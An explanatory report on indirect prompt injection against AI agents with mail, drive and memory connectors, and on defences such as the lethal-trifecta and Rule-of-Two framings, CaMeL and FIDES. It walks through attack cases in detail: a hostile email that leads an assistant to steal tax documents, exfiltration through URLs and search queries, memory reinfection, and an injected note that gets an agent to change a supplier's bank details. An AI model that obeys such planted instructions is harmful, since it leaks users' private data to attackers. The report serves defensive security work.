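# Computer-use agents with connectors, outbound channels and private memory: the risk from injected instructions and how to reduce it

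## Agents, connectors, memory and injected instructions

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools and reading their results. A tool may search the web, open a file, run a program or send a message. Since 2023, companies have connected such agents to people's mailboxes, calendars and cloud drives, and have added memory that stores facts about each user. These agents also read a lot of text written by strangers, such as web pages, incoming mail and shared documents. An agent may follow instructions that a stranger puts in that text, including instructions to send out the user's private data. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection. Its usual result is exfiltration, the unauthorised transfer of private data to an outsider.

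### The agent loop

Most of an agent is ordinary software wrapped around a model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this software for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and other agents follow the same pattern. The program assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, a description of each available tool, some facts about the working environment and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model either writes a final answer or requests a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a call, the program executes it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the extended prompt to the model. This repeats until the model writes a final answer for the user.

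A single request can set off hundreds of tool calls. When the user writes again, the program includes the earlier messages and tool calls in the next prompt. A paragraph from a web page read at the second step can therefore still be in the prompt at the fiftieth, unless the history has grown too long and the program has condensed it. If the assistant has memory, the program also adds stored facts about the user to the same prompt.

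All of this reaches the model as one sequence of tokens, which are numbered fragments of text. Codex labels each item with a role (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest to lowest priority). Developers train models to respect this ranking, but the learned tendency can fail. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) writes that models cannot reliably judge an instruction by its origin because everything ends up "glued together into a sequence of tokens".

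Prompt injection is harder to prevent than SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into, for example, the name field of a web form, and a badly built site runs it. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which pass the input to the database in a form that it can never execute. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, finds no equivalent for language models. He points out that a model only predicts the next token from the text so far, so it has no built-in separation between data and instructions. Training and labelling add some separation, which lowers the odds of an attack succeeding.

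### Computer use, connectors and memory

Agents can get private data in several ways. One is computer use, in which an agent operates a browser or desktop by reading the screen or page and clicking and typing. The agent in ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, works inside the user's own browser, according to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). It can take many of the actions the user could take there, including on sites where the user is logged in.

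A connector lets an agent read from, and sometimes write to, an outside account such as mail, a calendar or cloud files. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented in November 2024 as a replacement for custom links between each AI tool and each data source. OpenAI now calls its connectors "apps". As of December 2026, OpenAI's help page *Connected apps in ChatGPT* lists uses that include searching an account, creating or updating information in it, and starting a task automatically when a new Gmail message or Slack post arrives. Users can choose how often ChatGPT asks before it reads or acts. The loosest setting, available for some apps and accounts, allows all supported actions without further confirmation, and OpenAI warns that it carries elevated risk. A stricter setting makes ChatGPT ask more often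 but doesn't change the app's access to the account, which ends only when the app is disconnected.

Private memory is information about the user that the system stores and brings into later sessions. At first, ChatGPT saved memories only during a conversation and on a strong cue, typically a request to remember something. It now also compiles them in the background from past chats, as OpenAI explained in a 2026 account of the feature. Memory may also retain information from a connected app, unless the app or source restricts this, so a detail from one email can turn up weeks later in an unrelated task. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory made from it, according to OpenAI's instructions for removing remembered information.

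*Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in agents, treats memory as both a store of sensitive data and a route for attack. Memory persists across sessions, and the agent can write to it while working, so text from an outsider can lead the agent to save something that it reads in a later session.

### Injection and jailbreaking

Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, by analogy with SQL injection, for the mixing of trusted and untrusted text in one prompt. Untrusted content here means text or images that someone other than the user or developer could have written. Much of the early discussion, however, was about users typing hostile prompts into a chatbot themselves. In *Not what you've signed up for* (February 2023), Greshake, Endres and colleagues considered attackers other than the user. They used the term *indirect prompt injection*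 for an attack that places instructions in content the system will retrieve, so the attacker needs no access to the system. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line of text in a CV, knowing that the recruiter's software will pass the file to a language model for scoring.

Jailbreaking differs from indirect prompt injection, though people often confuse the two (Willison, 2024). In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) defines jailbreaks as prompts meant to get around a model's refusals to produce forbidden content. In an indirect injection, the user is the victim of a third party, which OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes as neither the user nor the AI. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does little against an injected instruction to forward a tax return, because forwarding a tax return is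 an ordinary thing for a user to want.

### One hostile email

An assistant might read a user's mail, open files on a cloud drive, browse the web, remember facts about the user and send mail. Greshake and colleagues built a similar assistant for their experiments, with tools for search, web pages, mail, an address book and a small memory, before the first commercial products of this kind launched. An attacker might want the user's tax documents and know only the user's email address.

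A mailbox accepts messages from strangers, so an attacker can email instructions for the assistant without breaking into anything. The email does not have to look odd. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the pretences fraudsters use to manipulate people, more than blunt commands to ignore earlier instructions.

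Retrieval comes next, when the user asks for a summary of unread mail. The assistant calls its mail tool, and the surrounding program adds the hostile message to the prompt along with the harmless ones. If the user has set up a task that runs on each new message, the email's arrival triggers this step without any request.

The model may treat the planted text as something to summarise, or it may follow it as part of the task. Models do not respond identically each time, so the same message can succeed on one run and fail on the next, and an attacker whose message fails can send more.

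Once the model follows the injected instructions, collecting the files is easy. The assistant searches the cloud drive for tax documents and opens them, using access that the user granted for good reasons. The drive accepts the requests because they come from an authorised account. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone without its privileges tricks it into using them. The attacker does not have to know where the files are, because a model that can plan can also look for them. In one of their tests on Microsoft's Bing Chat, Greshake and colleagues told the model only to persuade the user without raising suspicion, and it devised its own line of conversation.

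The theft is complete when the assistant attaches the documents to a new message and sends it to the attacker. The user may still receive a decent summary of the morning's mail. OpenAI has twice warned of much the same hypothetical attack, using tax documents in its article on Atlas and bank statements in its introduction to prompt injection.

If an assistant has memory, an attack can continue across sessions. Greshake and colleagues used an injection to make their test assistant save part of the attack in its memory. After they reset the assistant, it behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory, and the stored text reinfected it. The payload was harmless (the assistant began to talk like a pirate). The experiment used prepared content and a very simple memory, so it shows that reinfection can happen but not how often. In another demonstration, the assistant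 read the user's address book and emailed the injection to the contacts, whose own assistants might then read it.

### Ways out that do not look like messages

An outbound channel is any action that can take data out of the user's control. Removing the example assistant's ability to send mail would close the most obvious channel, but the assistant could still send data out by loading web addresses.

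When software requests a web page, the server receives the full address and commonly logs it. An address can include arbitrary text after the site's name. If injected instructions get the model to request an address on the attacker's server with private data in that text, the request itself delivers the data, whatever the server sends back. This leaves no message in the user's sent mail. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) notes that this may happen in the background, while the software loads an embedded image or prepares a link preview.

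ChatGPT had this weakness in 2023. An injection could make it display an image from any server, with data from the conversation in the image's address. That December, Willison (2023) recorded OpenAI's first countermeasure, a check on each image address before the image loads. Link previews in workplace chat can leak data in a similar way. Slack and Discord fetch links pasted into a conversation to show a title and picture, and Willison (2024) pointed out that an assistant with access to private data could leak some of it just by posting a link, even if nobody clicks it. Apps that post to Slack can prevent this by turning off previews for their messages.

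Search queries and requests to other connectors also carry data. In 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger tested ChatGPT's deep research mode, in which the agent works through many sources on its own for several minutes or longer. OpenAI required custom connectors for this mode to offer exactly two functions, search and fetch. This rule keeps the agent from altering or deleting records, but the agent can still send data in a query. In the test described in *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data*, on his blog Embrace The Red, Rehberger connected a project tracker and a server of his own. Following injected instructions, the agent took credentials from several tickets in the tracker and put them into a query to his server. Rehberger recommended against using sensitive sources and untrusted connectors in the same research session.

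Data can travel this way without an attacker. OpenAI states on its help page that ChatGPT can use information from connected apps to inform its web searches. Any tool that reads from someone else's server also sends data to that server.

### More tools at once

The assistants in early demonstrations had little information about their users, so attacks had to get it from the users themselves. When Greshake and colleagues tried to steal a user's real name through Bing Chat, their injected instructions made the chatbot persuade the user to reveal the name in conversation, then offer a link with the name encoded in it.

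Later products already held such information. OpenAI introduced memory in ChatGPT in February 2024, and Anthropic introduced its protocol for connectors that November. In April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, ChatGPT began to draw on all of a user's past conversations as well as the saved entries.

ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released on July 17, 2025, combined many of these parts. It had a visual browser running on a remote machine, a terminal for running code, the research abilities of an earlier product, and connectors to sources such as Google Drive. OpenAI restricted the terminal's network access and left memory off at launch, citing the risk that injections would try to extract data from it. OpenAI wrote in the system card that prompt injections could have a higher impact than in its previous launches because the agent "has access to more tools simultaneously".

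## Why private data, outside text and a way to send are dangerous together

In June 2025, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, Willison named this combination of abilities the lethal trifecta. An agent has it when it can read the user's private data, takes in untrusted content, and can send data to an outsider. The theft of the tax documents fails if any one of these is missing. For example, a chatbot that reads web pages but has no information about its user has no private data to leak, and an attacker can't plant instructions for an assistant that searches private files but never reads a stranger's text.

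Willison listed more than a dozen products, including ChatGPT and Slack, in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of data theft. The vendors fixed nearly all of these flaws promptly, usually by closing the outbound channel. People who assemble their own agent from connectors can't count on such a fix, because no single vendor controls the combination.

Sometimes one connector supplies private data, outside text and a way to send. GitHub's official server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) let an agent read public issues, which anyone can file, read private repositories, and open pull requests. Researchers planted instructions in an issue, and the agent copied data from private repositories into a public pull request. An agent that reads issues but has no access to private repositories cannot leak their data this way.

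### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the idea into a rule for developers. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties within a session:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three and the agent can't start a new session partway through, the agent should not work autonomously. Its actions need human approval or some other reliable check.

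Meta's example is a hypothetical Email-Bot that reads a user's inbox and sends replies. A spam message could contain instructions to collect the inbox's contents and forward them to the attacker. To reduce this risk, the developer could let the bot read mail only from trustworthy senders, so that the spam never reaches the model. Alternatively, the developer could run the bot in a test environment with no real data, or let it send mail only to trusted recipients or only after a person has checked the draft.

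Both formulations cover data theft, but only Meta's covers attacks in which no data leaves. An injected instruction to delete files or change a supplier's bank details can do serious harm without sending anything out, and Meta's third property covers it because the agent changes state. Willison welcomed this addition in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), since the trifecta describes only exfiltration. Meta's second property is also wider, because it includes sensitive systems such as production settings. Meta's formulation applies "within a session", a limit that the trifecta doesn't have and that causes problems once an agent has memory.

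### Theft as a conjunction

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, divides a successful theft into five conditions, all of them necessary:

S ∧ T ∧ A ∧ E ∧ R

∧ means "and". S is access to a secret, T is the activation of a trigger, and A is the authority to propose or execute an action. E is an allowed outbound channel, and R is an adversary who can receive or decode what comes out. Matsuoka focuses mostly on dormant instructions that a later message activates. With a single hostile email, nothing lies dormant, and T holds when the model begins to follow the planted text.

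The leak requires all five conditions, so breaking any one of them stops it. In the tax-document example, disconnecting the cloud drive breaks S, because the assistant can no longer open the files. T fails if the model treats the email as something to summarise. If the surrounding software refuses every tool call that the user's task doesn't need, the model lacks the authority (A) to collect the documents, whatever it has read. Blocking all outgoing messages and web requests breaks E. Letting the assistant write only to the user's accountant breaks R, because the attacker doesn't receive the documents even if they go out.

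Some of these breaks are more reliable than others. T depends on the model's behaviour, which nobody can guarantee, while ordinary software can enforce limits on access, authority and sending. Matsuoka's analysis of attacks that destroy data similarly contrasts checks on meaning, which may be incomplete, with an authorisation gate outside the model, which can reliably block an action.

The defender needs only one break, but it has to hold everywhere. E, for example, is false only when every outbound channel is closed.

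### Counting the routes

Suppose an assistant has three sources of outside text (incoming mail, web pages and shared documents), three private stores (the mailbox, the cloud drive and memory) and three outbound channels (sending mail, loading web addresses and running search queries). A route for stealing data combines one of each, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible routes. For example, an instruction in a shared document could lead the assistant to look up something in memory and put it in a search query.

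The user then connects a workplace chat service, which adds a source of outside text (messages from guests), a private store (the user's direct messages) and a channel (posting). There are now 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 routes, 37 of them new. Only one of the new routes stays inside the chat service. The other 36 combine it with a source, store or channel the assistant already had, so a security review of the chat connector alone would miss them.

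Removing one channel from the original assistant leaves 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 routes, and removing all three channels leaves none, however many stores and sources remain.

This arithmetic counts routes and does not measure probability. Cutting a third of the routes may not cut a third of the risk, because the attacker can switch to another channel. Multiplying separate chances for Matsuoka's five conditions would not give the chance of theft either, because the conditions are not independent. An attacker writes the planted text to suit the tools the agent is likely to have. Matsuoka also warns that the paper's separate formulas for destructive attacks "are not probability products". We can say only that theft is no more likely than its least likely condition.

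*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,360 MCP servers. It found 128 with a tool that could bring in outside text, 155 with one that could read private data and 96 with one that could send data out. Only 2 servers had all three, but an agent can also get all three by connecting to one server from each group, and there are about 1.9 million ways to choose them.

The researchers built ten chains of tools, nine of them by randomly pairing tools across servers, and tried each chain ten times in the coding program Cursor with automatic execution on. Nine chains leaked data at least once. The most successful chain, which fetched a web page, read a local file and emailed its contents, worked in 8 of 10 attempts. The chain that never worked went from a scraped web page through a project board to a music catalogue, and the researchers attribute its failure to how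 little the tools had to do with one another. They attribute the leaks to MCP, which doesn't isolate retrieved text from tool calls or limit tools to the access a task needs.

Invariant Labs (2025), a research group within the security company Snyk, has built a scanner that looks for dangerous combinations of this kind, using a method the group calls toxic flow analysis.

### What memory does to a rule about sessions

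Under Meta's rule, a new session counts as a clean start because the model begins with a fresh context window (the text it can process at one time). But a new session clears only the conversation and leaves the agent's memory in place.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, define a session as a bounded run of an agent with its own temporary context. Text from one session can affect a later one only through persistent state, such as memory, a file or a database. The attack they describe has four stages: the attacker's text enters during one session, some version of it persists, a later session loads that version into the prompt, and it changes what the agent does. The stored version may be a summary that shares no wording with the original. The attacker doesn't have to be present for the last stage or know what the user will ask.

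Suppose that on Monday an assistant researches hotels on the web. It can't access mail, files or existing memories, but it can save a note about what it found. On Thursday, in a new session, it works through the user's tax folder and emails the accountant. Each session appears to follow the rule, because Monday's has no private data and Thursday's has no new outside text. But if Monday's note carries a planted instruction into Thursday's session, that session has all three properties.

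In notes on Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a security researcher asked whether "change state" includes the agent's internal state. Counting a memory write as a change of state would not solve this case, because Monday's session would still have only two of the properties. The developer would instead have to treat whatever Thursday's session loads from memory as untrustworthy input, unless no outsider could have influenced it. This is a demanding standard for an assistant that compiles memories from past chats in the background, as ChatGPT does. Its memory holds private facts and may hold traces of strangers' text, so a session that loads it can have two of Meta's properties before the user types anything. Under the rule, the assistant could not change anything or send anything out without supervision.

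*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) points out that an injection usually lasts no longer than its session if the agent has no persistent memory. Many defences assume this. *Zombie Agents* (2026) concludes that the assumption does not hold for agents with long-term memory, and that shortening or summarising the stored text does not reliably remove malicious instructions.

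Memory also lets an attacker take more at once. Matsuoka notes that it can expose facts from many earlier interactions to a single compromised run. In a test case from *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), an agent stores a confidential revenue forecast on day 1 and retrieves it for an operations report on day 4. A check on the documents the agent opened on day 4 would miss the forecast.

Agents that each follow the Rule of Two can have a similar gap when they work as a team. Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, built an accounts-payable team of five such agents. Only the email agent could read messages from outside the firm, and it had no other tools. But the agents passed text to one another, so a supplier's email could influence the coordinator, which could see the firm's bank information and edit its list of payees. Alhindi ran the team 40 times with a hostile note in an email in the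 mailbox. The note reached the coordinator in 23 runs, and in 7 of them the coordinator changed the supplier's bank account on file. No payment went to the attacker during the test, but the next payment to that supplier would have used the false details. Alhindi then replaced the email agent with a simple parser that passed on only the invoice fields. In 40 further runs, no part of the note reached any agent.

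Alhindi checks for such cases by tracing the text through the whole team of agents. The team breaks the rule if untrusted text and private data can both reach an agent that can change state or send something out. The check would also cover memory if we treated each session as an agent and memory as a link between sessions.

### Objections

People want assistants that read their mail, look things up and act on what they find. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar calls the danger "the architectural cost of usefulness" and says pilot projects fail when companies constrain their agents too much. Meta concedes that some uses people want will not fit the rule easily, such as background processes where stopping for approval is disruptive or ineffective.

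This objection is about what developers give up by following the rule, and the danger remains. Developers can also give up less by controlling how an agent combines the three abilities. In one of Meta's examples, an agent starts on the open web without private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. In another, a travel assistant can load web addresses returned by trusted sources but none that it has composed itself. Software can enforce limits like these without relying on the model's judgement.

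They have weak points, though. Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning blindly. A list of trusted senders fails if an attacker takes over a trusted account, which is why Alhindi's hostile email came from the supplier's usual address. Some jobs, such as answering strangers' questions from private records, need all three properties in the same step. The rule offers only supervision for those jobs, so the objection still applies to them.

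Critics of the rule also point out that two properties can be enough to cause harm, although Meta's original diagram labelled the overlap between any two as "safe". Willison objected that an agent which reads untrusted text and can change state may do damage even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property covers any sensitive system, private or not, so an agent without it can only change things that the user's security doesn't depend on, as in a tight sandbox. This answers the objection by defining the second property broadly, but it leaves developers to decide which systems are sensitive. For example, a false entry in a public wiki could mislead people even though the wiki holds no secrets.

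Meta changed the label to "lower risk". One of the post's authors explained that the rule is the minimum needed to prevent the most severe results of prompt injection, and is not enough to make an agent secure. Even an agent with no way to send data can give its user false advice, or offer a link that leaks data when clicked.

The last objection is that the combination might be an acceptable risk if a model rarely obeys planted instructions. *The Economist* argued in September 2025 that AI engineers should learn from Victorian builders, who overbuilt because they could not trust their iron. In *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"*, Willison agreed that software built on language models needs tolerances and redundancy, but argued that this does not work for security because an attacker will look for the 1% of attacks that get through. He thinks the only reliable prevention is to remove part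 of the trifecta, and the outbound channel is generally the easiest to remove.

If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would have a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, and 95% in 300. Real attempts aren't independent, because a provider that notices the first few may block the rest, and an attacker who learns from failures can do better than these figures suggest. Willison cites a 2025 study by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, who used adaptive attacks (attacks revised in response to the defence they face) to get past 12 published defences. For most of those defences, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero.

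A low measured rate is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Zhao and colleagues recorded no thefts in 75 attempts on GPT-5 or in 75 on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even if the attempts were independent, the 95% upper bound on each model's true rate is nearly 4%, and that bound applies only to the three prompts they used.

The objection has some merit when the data has little value or the user can undo the action. An attack success rate that is acceptable to one user may still be too high for a provider. At 0.1%, a hostile email that reached a million assistants would succeed about a thousand times.

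## Designs that restrict where data can flow

An agent can hold private data, read outside text and send messages, and still resist data theft, if ordinary software controls where each piece of data can go. Several research groups have built agents on the assumption that a model will sometimes follow a planted instruction. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, state the underlying principle that once an agent has read untrusted content, that content must be unable to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can meet this standard, so each of their six patterns limits what the agent can do.

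### Planning before reading

The strictest pattern is the action selector. The model turns the user's request into one of a fixed list of actions and never sees the result, so text planted there can't influence it. For example, a customer-service agent might fetch a link to the last order or open the password settings. The agent can't do tasks that require the model to read the results, such as summarising an email.

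In the plan-then-execute pattern, the agent lists its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to the boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then email the boss. An injected instruction in a calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient, but it can change the body of the email.

The map-reduce pattern gives each document to a separate model without tools, which returns a narrow answer, such as yes or no. An agent that collects invoices could use this pattern to check whether each file is an invoice. A malicious file can cause the model to misclassify it as an invoice, but it can't affect how the agent reads the other files. Context minimisation deals with hostile text in the user's own request, perhaps pasted from a website. The software deletes the request from the prompt after the model has turned it into another form, such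 as a database query.

The dual-LLM pattern, which Willison (2023) proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, is more flexible. It splits the assistant into two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted content. A quarantined model reads that content and has no tools. The quarantined model's answers are stored in named variables, and the privileged model sees only the variable names. Ordinary software fills in the values when a tool runs.

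Separating the privileged model from the quarantined model protects the choice of actions but not the values those actions use. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address, so an instruction planted there can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then sends the document to that address, even though it never read the planted instruction.

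### CaMeL

Debenedetti and others at Google DeepMind pointed out this flaw in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) and built a system, CaMeL, to fix it. It is an example of the sixth pattern, code-then-execute, in which the agent writes a program for the whole task. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, follows a request to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

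1. The privileged model receives only the user's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the last email, has the quarantined model find Bob's address in it, and sends the reminder to that address.
2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the email. It attaches tags, which CaMeL calls capabilities, that record where the data came from and who may read it.
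3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. It can't call tools, and its answer must have the format of an email address.
4. The interpreter records that the address came from the email, which makes the address untrusted too.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy. Fetching the last email is always allowed, but sending mail requires a trusted recipient. If the address is unknown, the system can ask the user to approve the message.

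The quarantined model has the easier job, so it can be a small model running on the user's own computer. The company that provides the planning model then never receives the contents of the mailbox.

Because the program is written before it runs, software can also check it in advance. *CaMeLoT* (2026) checks 22 of the 28 CaMeL policies this way. The policies were written for AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks with planted attacks. The other six depend on values that exist only once the program is running.

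### FIDES and its labels

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that keeps the usual agent loop, in which the model chooses one action at a time. FIDES attaches two labels to every piece of data. An integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted. A confidentiality label marks it as public or secret, or lists the people who may read it.

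When the agent combines data, the result gets the stricter label. It is untrusted if any of its sources is, and its permitted readers are those who could read all of them:

readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example without an attacker. Alex asks an agent to answer some email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has asked about them. Once the agent has read both messages, the permitted readers of its reply are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the software won't let the agent send it to Marco without Alex's approval.

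FIDES checks two basic rules before a tool call. It allows a consequential action only if the choice of tool and all its arguments are trusted, and it allows data to be sent only if everyone who can read the channel is permitted to read that data. The second rule limits what the agent can leak, but doesn't by itself stop an injection from influencing the agent.

These rules are very restrictive when applied to an ordinary agent. One untrusted email makes the whole conversation untrusted, and the software blocks every later consequential action. FIDES avoids this by moving untrusted parts of a tool result into variables, much as in the dual-LLM pattern, while the planner still sees the trusted parts. If the planner needs information from a variable, it can query a quarantined model and limit the form of the answer. For example, a yes or no on whether the email proposes a meeting is enough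 to decide whether to create a calendar event. A policy may accept that answer even though it came from untrusted text, because a yes or no can't carry an instruction.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES in May as an experimental part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers. Microsoft and GitHub also built a prototype for GitHub's command-line coding agent. GitHub's MCP server can now label content from public repositories as untrusted and content from private ones as private. An agent that has read both can't post publicly on its own, which would stop the theft through a public issue described earlier.

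### A file for a colleague

Suppose the user tells the example assistant to send the budget file to Dana, a colleague, at the address in her latest email, but an attacker has sent a message under Dana's name that gives a different address. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) tested similar attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 with its default safeguards. In two of ten test tasks, the model mistook a lookalike sender for the real one and sent the requested sales report to the impostor.

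CaMeL fixes the plan before the assistant opens the mailbox: find Dana's latest email, extract the address, fetch the budget file and send it. The search finds the hostile message, and the quarantined model returns the attacker's address. The address is well formed, but the interpreter has recorded that it came from an email. The policy accepts only recipients whom the user typed in or already trusts, so the interpreter stops the call and shows the user a request for approval.

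With FIDES, the decision to send mail is trusted because the planner never saw the email's text. The recipient is untrusted, so a policy that requires a trusted recipient blocks the call. The same policy can still allow untrusted text in the body of a message. The file's confidentiality label also lists only the user and Dana as permitted readers, so the software would refuse to send the file to the attacker even if someone had wrongly marked the new address as trusted.

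Neither system has to detect that the email is suspicious. For the same reason, both would stop the call if Dana really had changed her address. The user could avoid the problem by asking the assistant to take Dana's address from the address book. The hostile email would then have no effect, as long as strangers can't add entries to the address book.

A vaguer request gives the attacker more influence. If the user asks the assistant to send Dana "the file she asked for", the hostile email can supply the name of a different file, and Dana would receive that file if she is allowed to read it.

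### What the software guarantees

In CaMeL and other dual-LLM agents with a fixed plan, untrusted content can't add a tool call. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows this in a formal model of such agents. An injection can only make the quarantined model give a wrong answer, which the plan then uses. The tags and policies have to protect against harmful values.

For FIDES, Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy:

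if d₁ =ᴸ d₂, then g(d₁) =ᴸ g(d₂)

Here d₁ and d₂ are two versions of the stored data, and =ᴸ means that their public parts match. The function g is the combined effect of the agent's steps. If two versions differ only in their secrets, the same steps must leave their public parts identical, so the agent can't copy a secret into a public place.

The proof assumes that the labels are correct and that the software knows which data each tool reads and changes. It also assumes that the user's request, the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions are all trustworthy. This last assumption matters for connectors, because an outside company may write their tool descriptions. The proof does not cover side channels such as timing and the size of network packets.

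### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. An ordinary agent allowed 152 successful attacks, while FIDES allowed 21 with its policy checks off and none with them on. These counts exclude cases that the researchers thought AgentDojo had misjudged. The checks also stopped many legitimate tasks. The table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

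| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policy | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policy | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The simple average over the four settings is 84% for the ordinary agent without a policy, 42% for the same agent with one, and 50% for FIDES. Better models reduce the loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41%, mainly because o1 handled variables better.

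Some of the loss comes from tasks that require the agent to read data before it can choose its next step. Costa and colleagues call these tasks data-dependent. They call a task data-independent if one sequence of tool calls and a single final response solve it whatever the data turn out to be. Data-dependent tasks make up 5% of the workspace tasks but more than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids.

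The researchers also used the attacks in AgentDojo to choose the labels, marking a type of data as untrusted if at least one attack used it. Someone deploying an agent doesn't know in advance where attacks will arrive, and would have to mark more data as untrusted or risk missing some attacks. The result of zero successful attacks is therefore good evidence that FIDES enforces its labels, but weak evidence that developers will mark the right data as untrusted.

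*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) found that CaMeL's policies also roughly halved the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks it completed, to 37.5%. In a comparison of three systems by *Agent-Sentry* (2026), CaMeL blocked the most attacks (99.3%) but completed far fewer tasks than the paper's own system.

More precise policies can recover some of the lost tasks. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compared two policies on AgentDojo, adding each to the benchmark's built-in defence. The agent completed 83.7% of tasks with the built-in defence alone, 33.2% with FIDES's policy added, and 62.5% with a policy based on where each argument came from. Both policies kept the attack success rate below 1%. The origin-based policy did better because it allows some actions after the agent has read untrusted content, as long as the arguments have an acceptable source. The agent in *The LLMbda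 Calculus* did better still on the banking tasks, completing about as many with its policy on as CaMeL did without one, and it resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks.

### What can still go wrong

None of these designs prevents an outsider's text from misleading the user. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the quarantined model return an empty summary. They didn't count attacks of this kind as successful if the agent's actions stayed the same and no secret leaked. That is reasonable for a test of data theft, but a false summary can still harm a user who acts on it.

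Policies can also be wrong. CaMeL's users must write and maintain their own. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says this makes him "deeply nervous" because he has trouble thinking through such policies himself. In Microsoft's Agent Framework, a tool that the developer forgets to label counts as trusted and public, so a new connector could bypass the checks unnoticed. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead. Its GitHub prototype treats everything in a private repository as trusted, which would be a mistake if an employee had pasted in a customer's bug report.

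The software that tracks the data may also have flaws. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports unexpected behaviour in how CaMeL's interpreter passes on tags. It also describes a gap in CaMeL's error recovery. When a program fails, the planner tries again using the error message, which may contain untrusted text, but the new attempt starts without any tags. CaMeL censors error messages to reduce this risk, but this has no formal guarantee.

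Many blocked calls end in a request for approval. In the example, a dialog box shows the attacker's address, and the file is safe only if the user notices that the address isn't Dana's. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. An overly strict policy makes this worse by triggering more requests. Microsoft suggests that the dialog show where the untrusted data came from and who would gain access to what.

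Secrets can also leak through the agent's choice of action. Suppose the user asks the assistant to book a specialist if a test result in the mailbox is positive. The booking request may contain no medical data, but anyone who sees it can infer the result. Explicit secrecy doesn't cover this case, because it compares only runs in which the agent takes the same steps. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* describes a possible attack in which the plan branches on an answer from the quarantined model, and an injection makes that answer depend on the user's private notes. The attacker learns one bit from which branch the plan takes, even if every value has the correct tag. Costa and colleagues chose not to prevent these leaks, because doing so would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent has read a secret.

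### Agents that work from a screen

Computer-use agents are harder to protect by restricting where data can flow. A call to send an email has a clear meaning, but a click might log in, delete a file or open a malicious site, depending on what is under the pointer. The agent normally looks at the screen before every step, and the screen mixes the site's own buttons with text from strangers.

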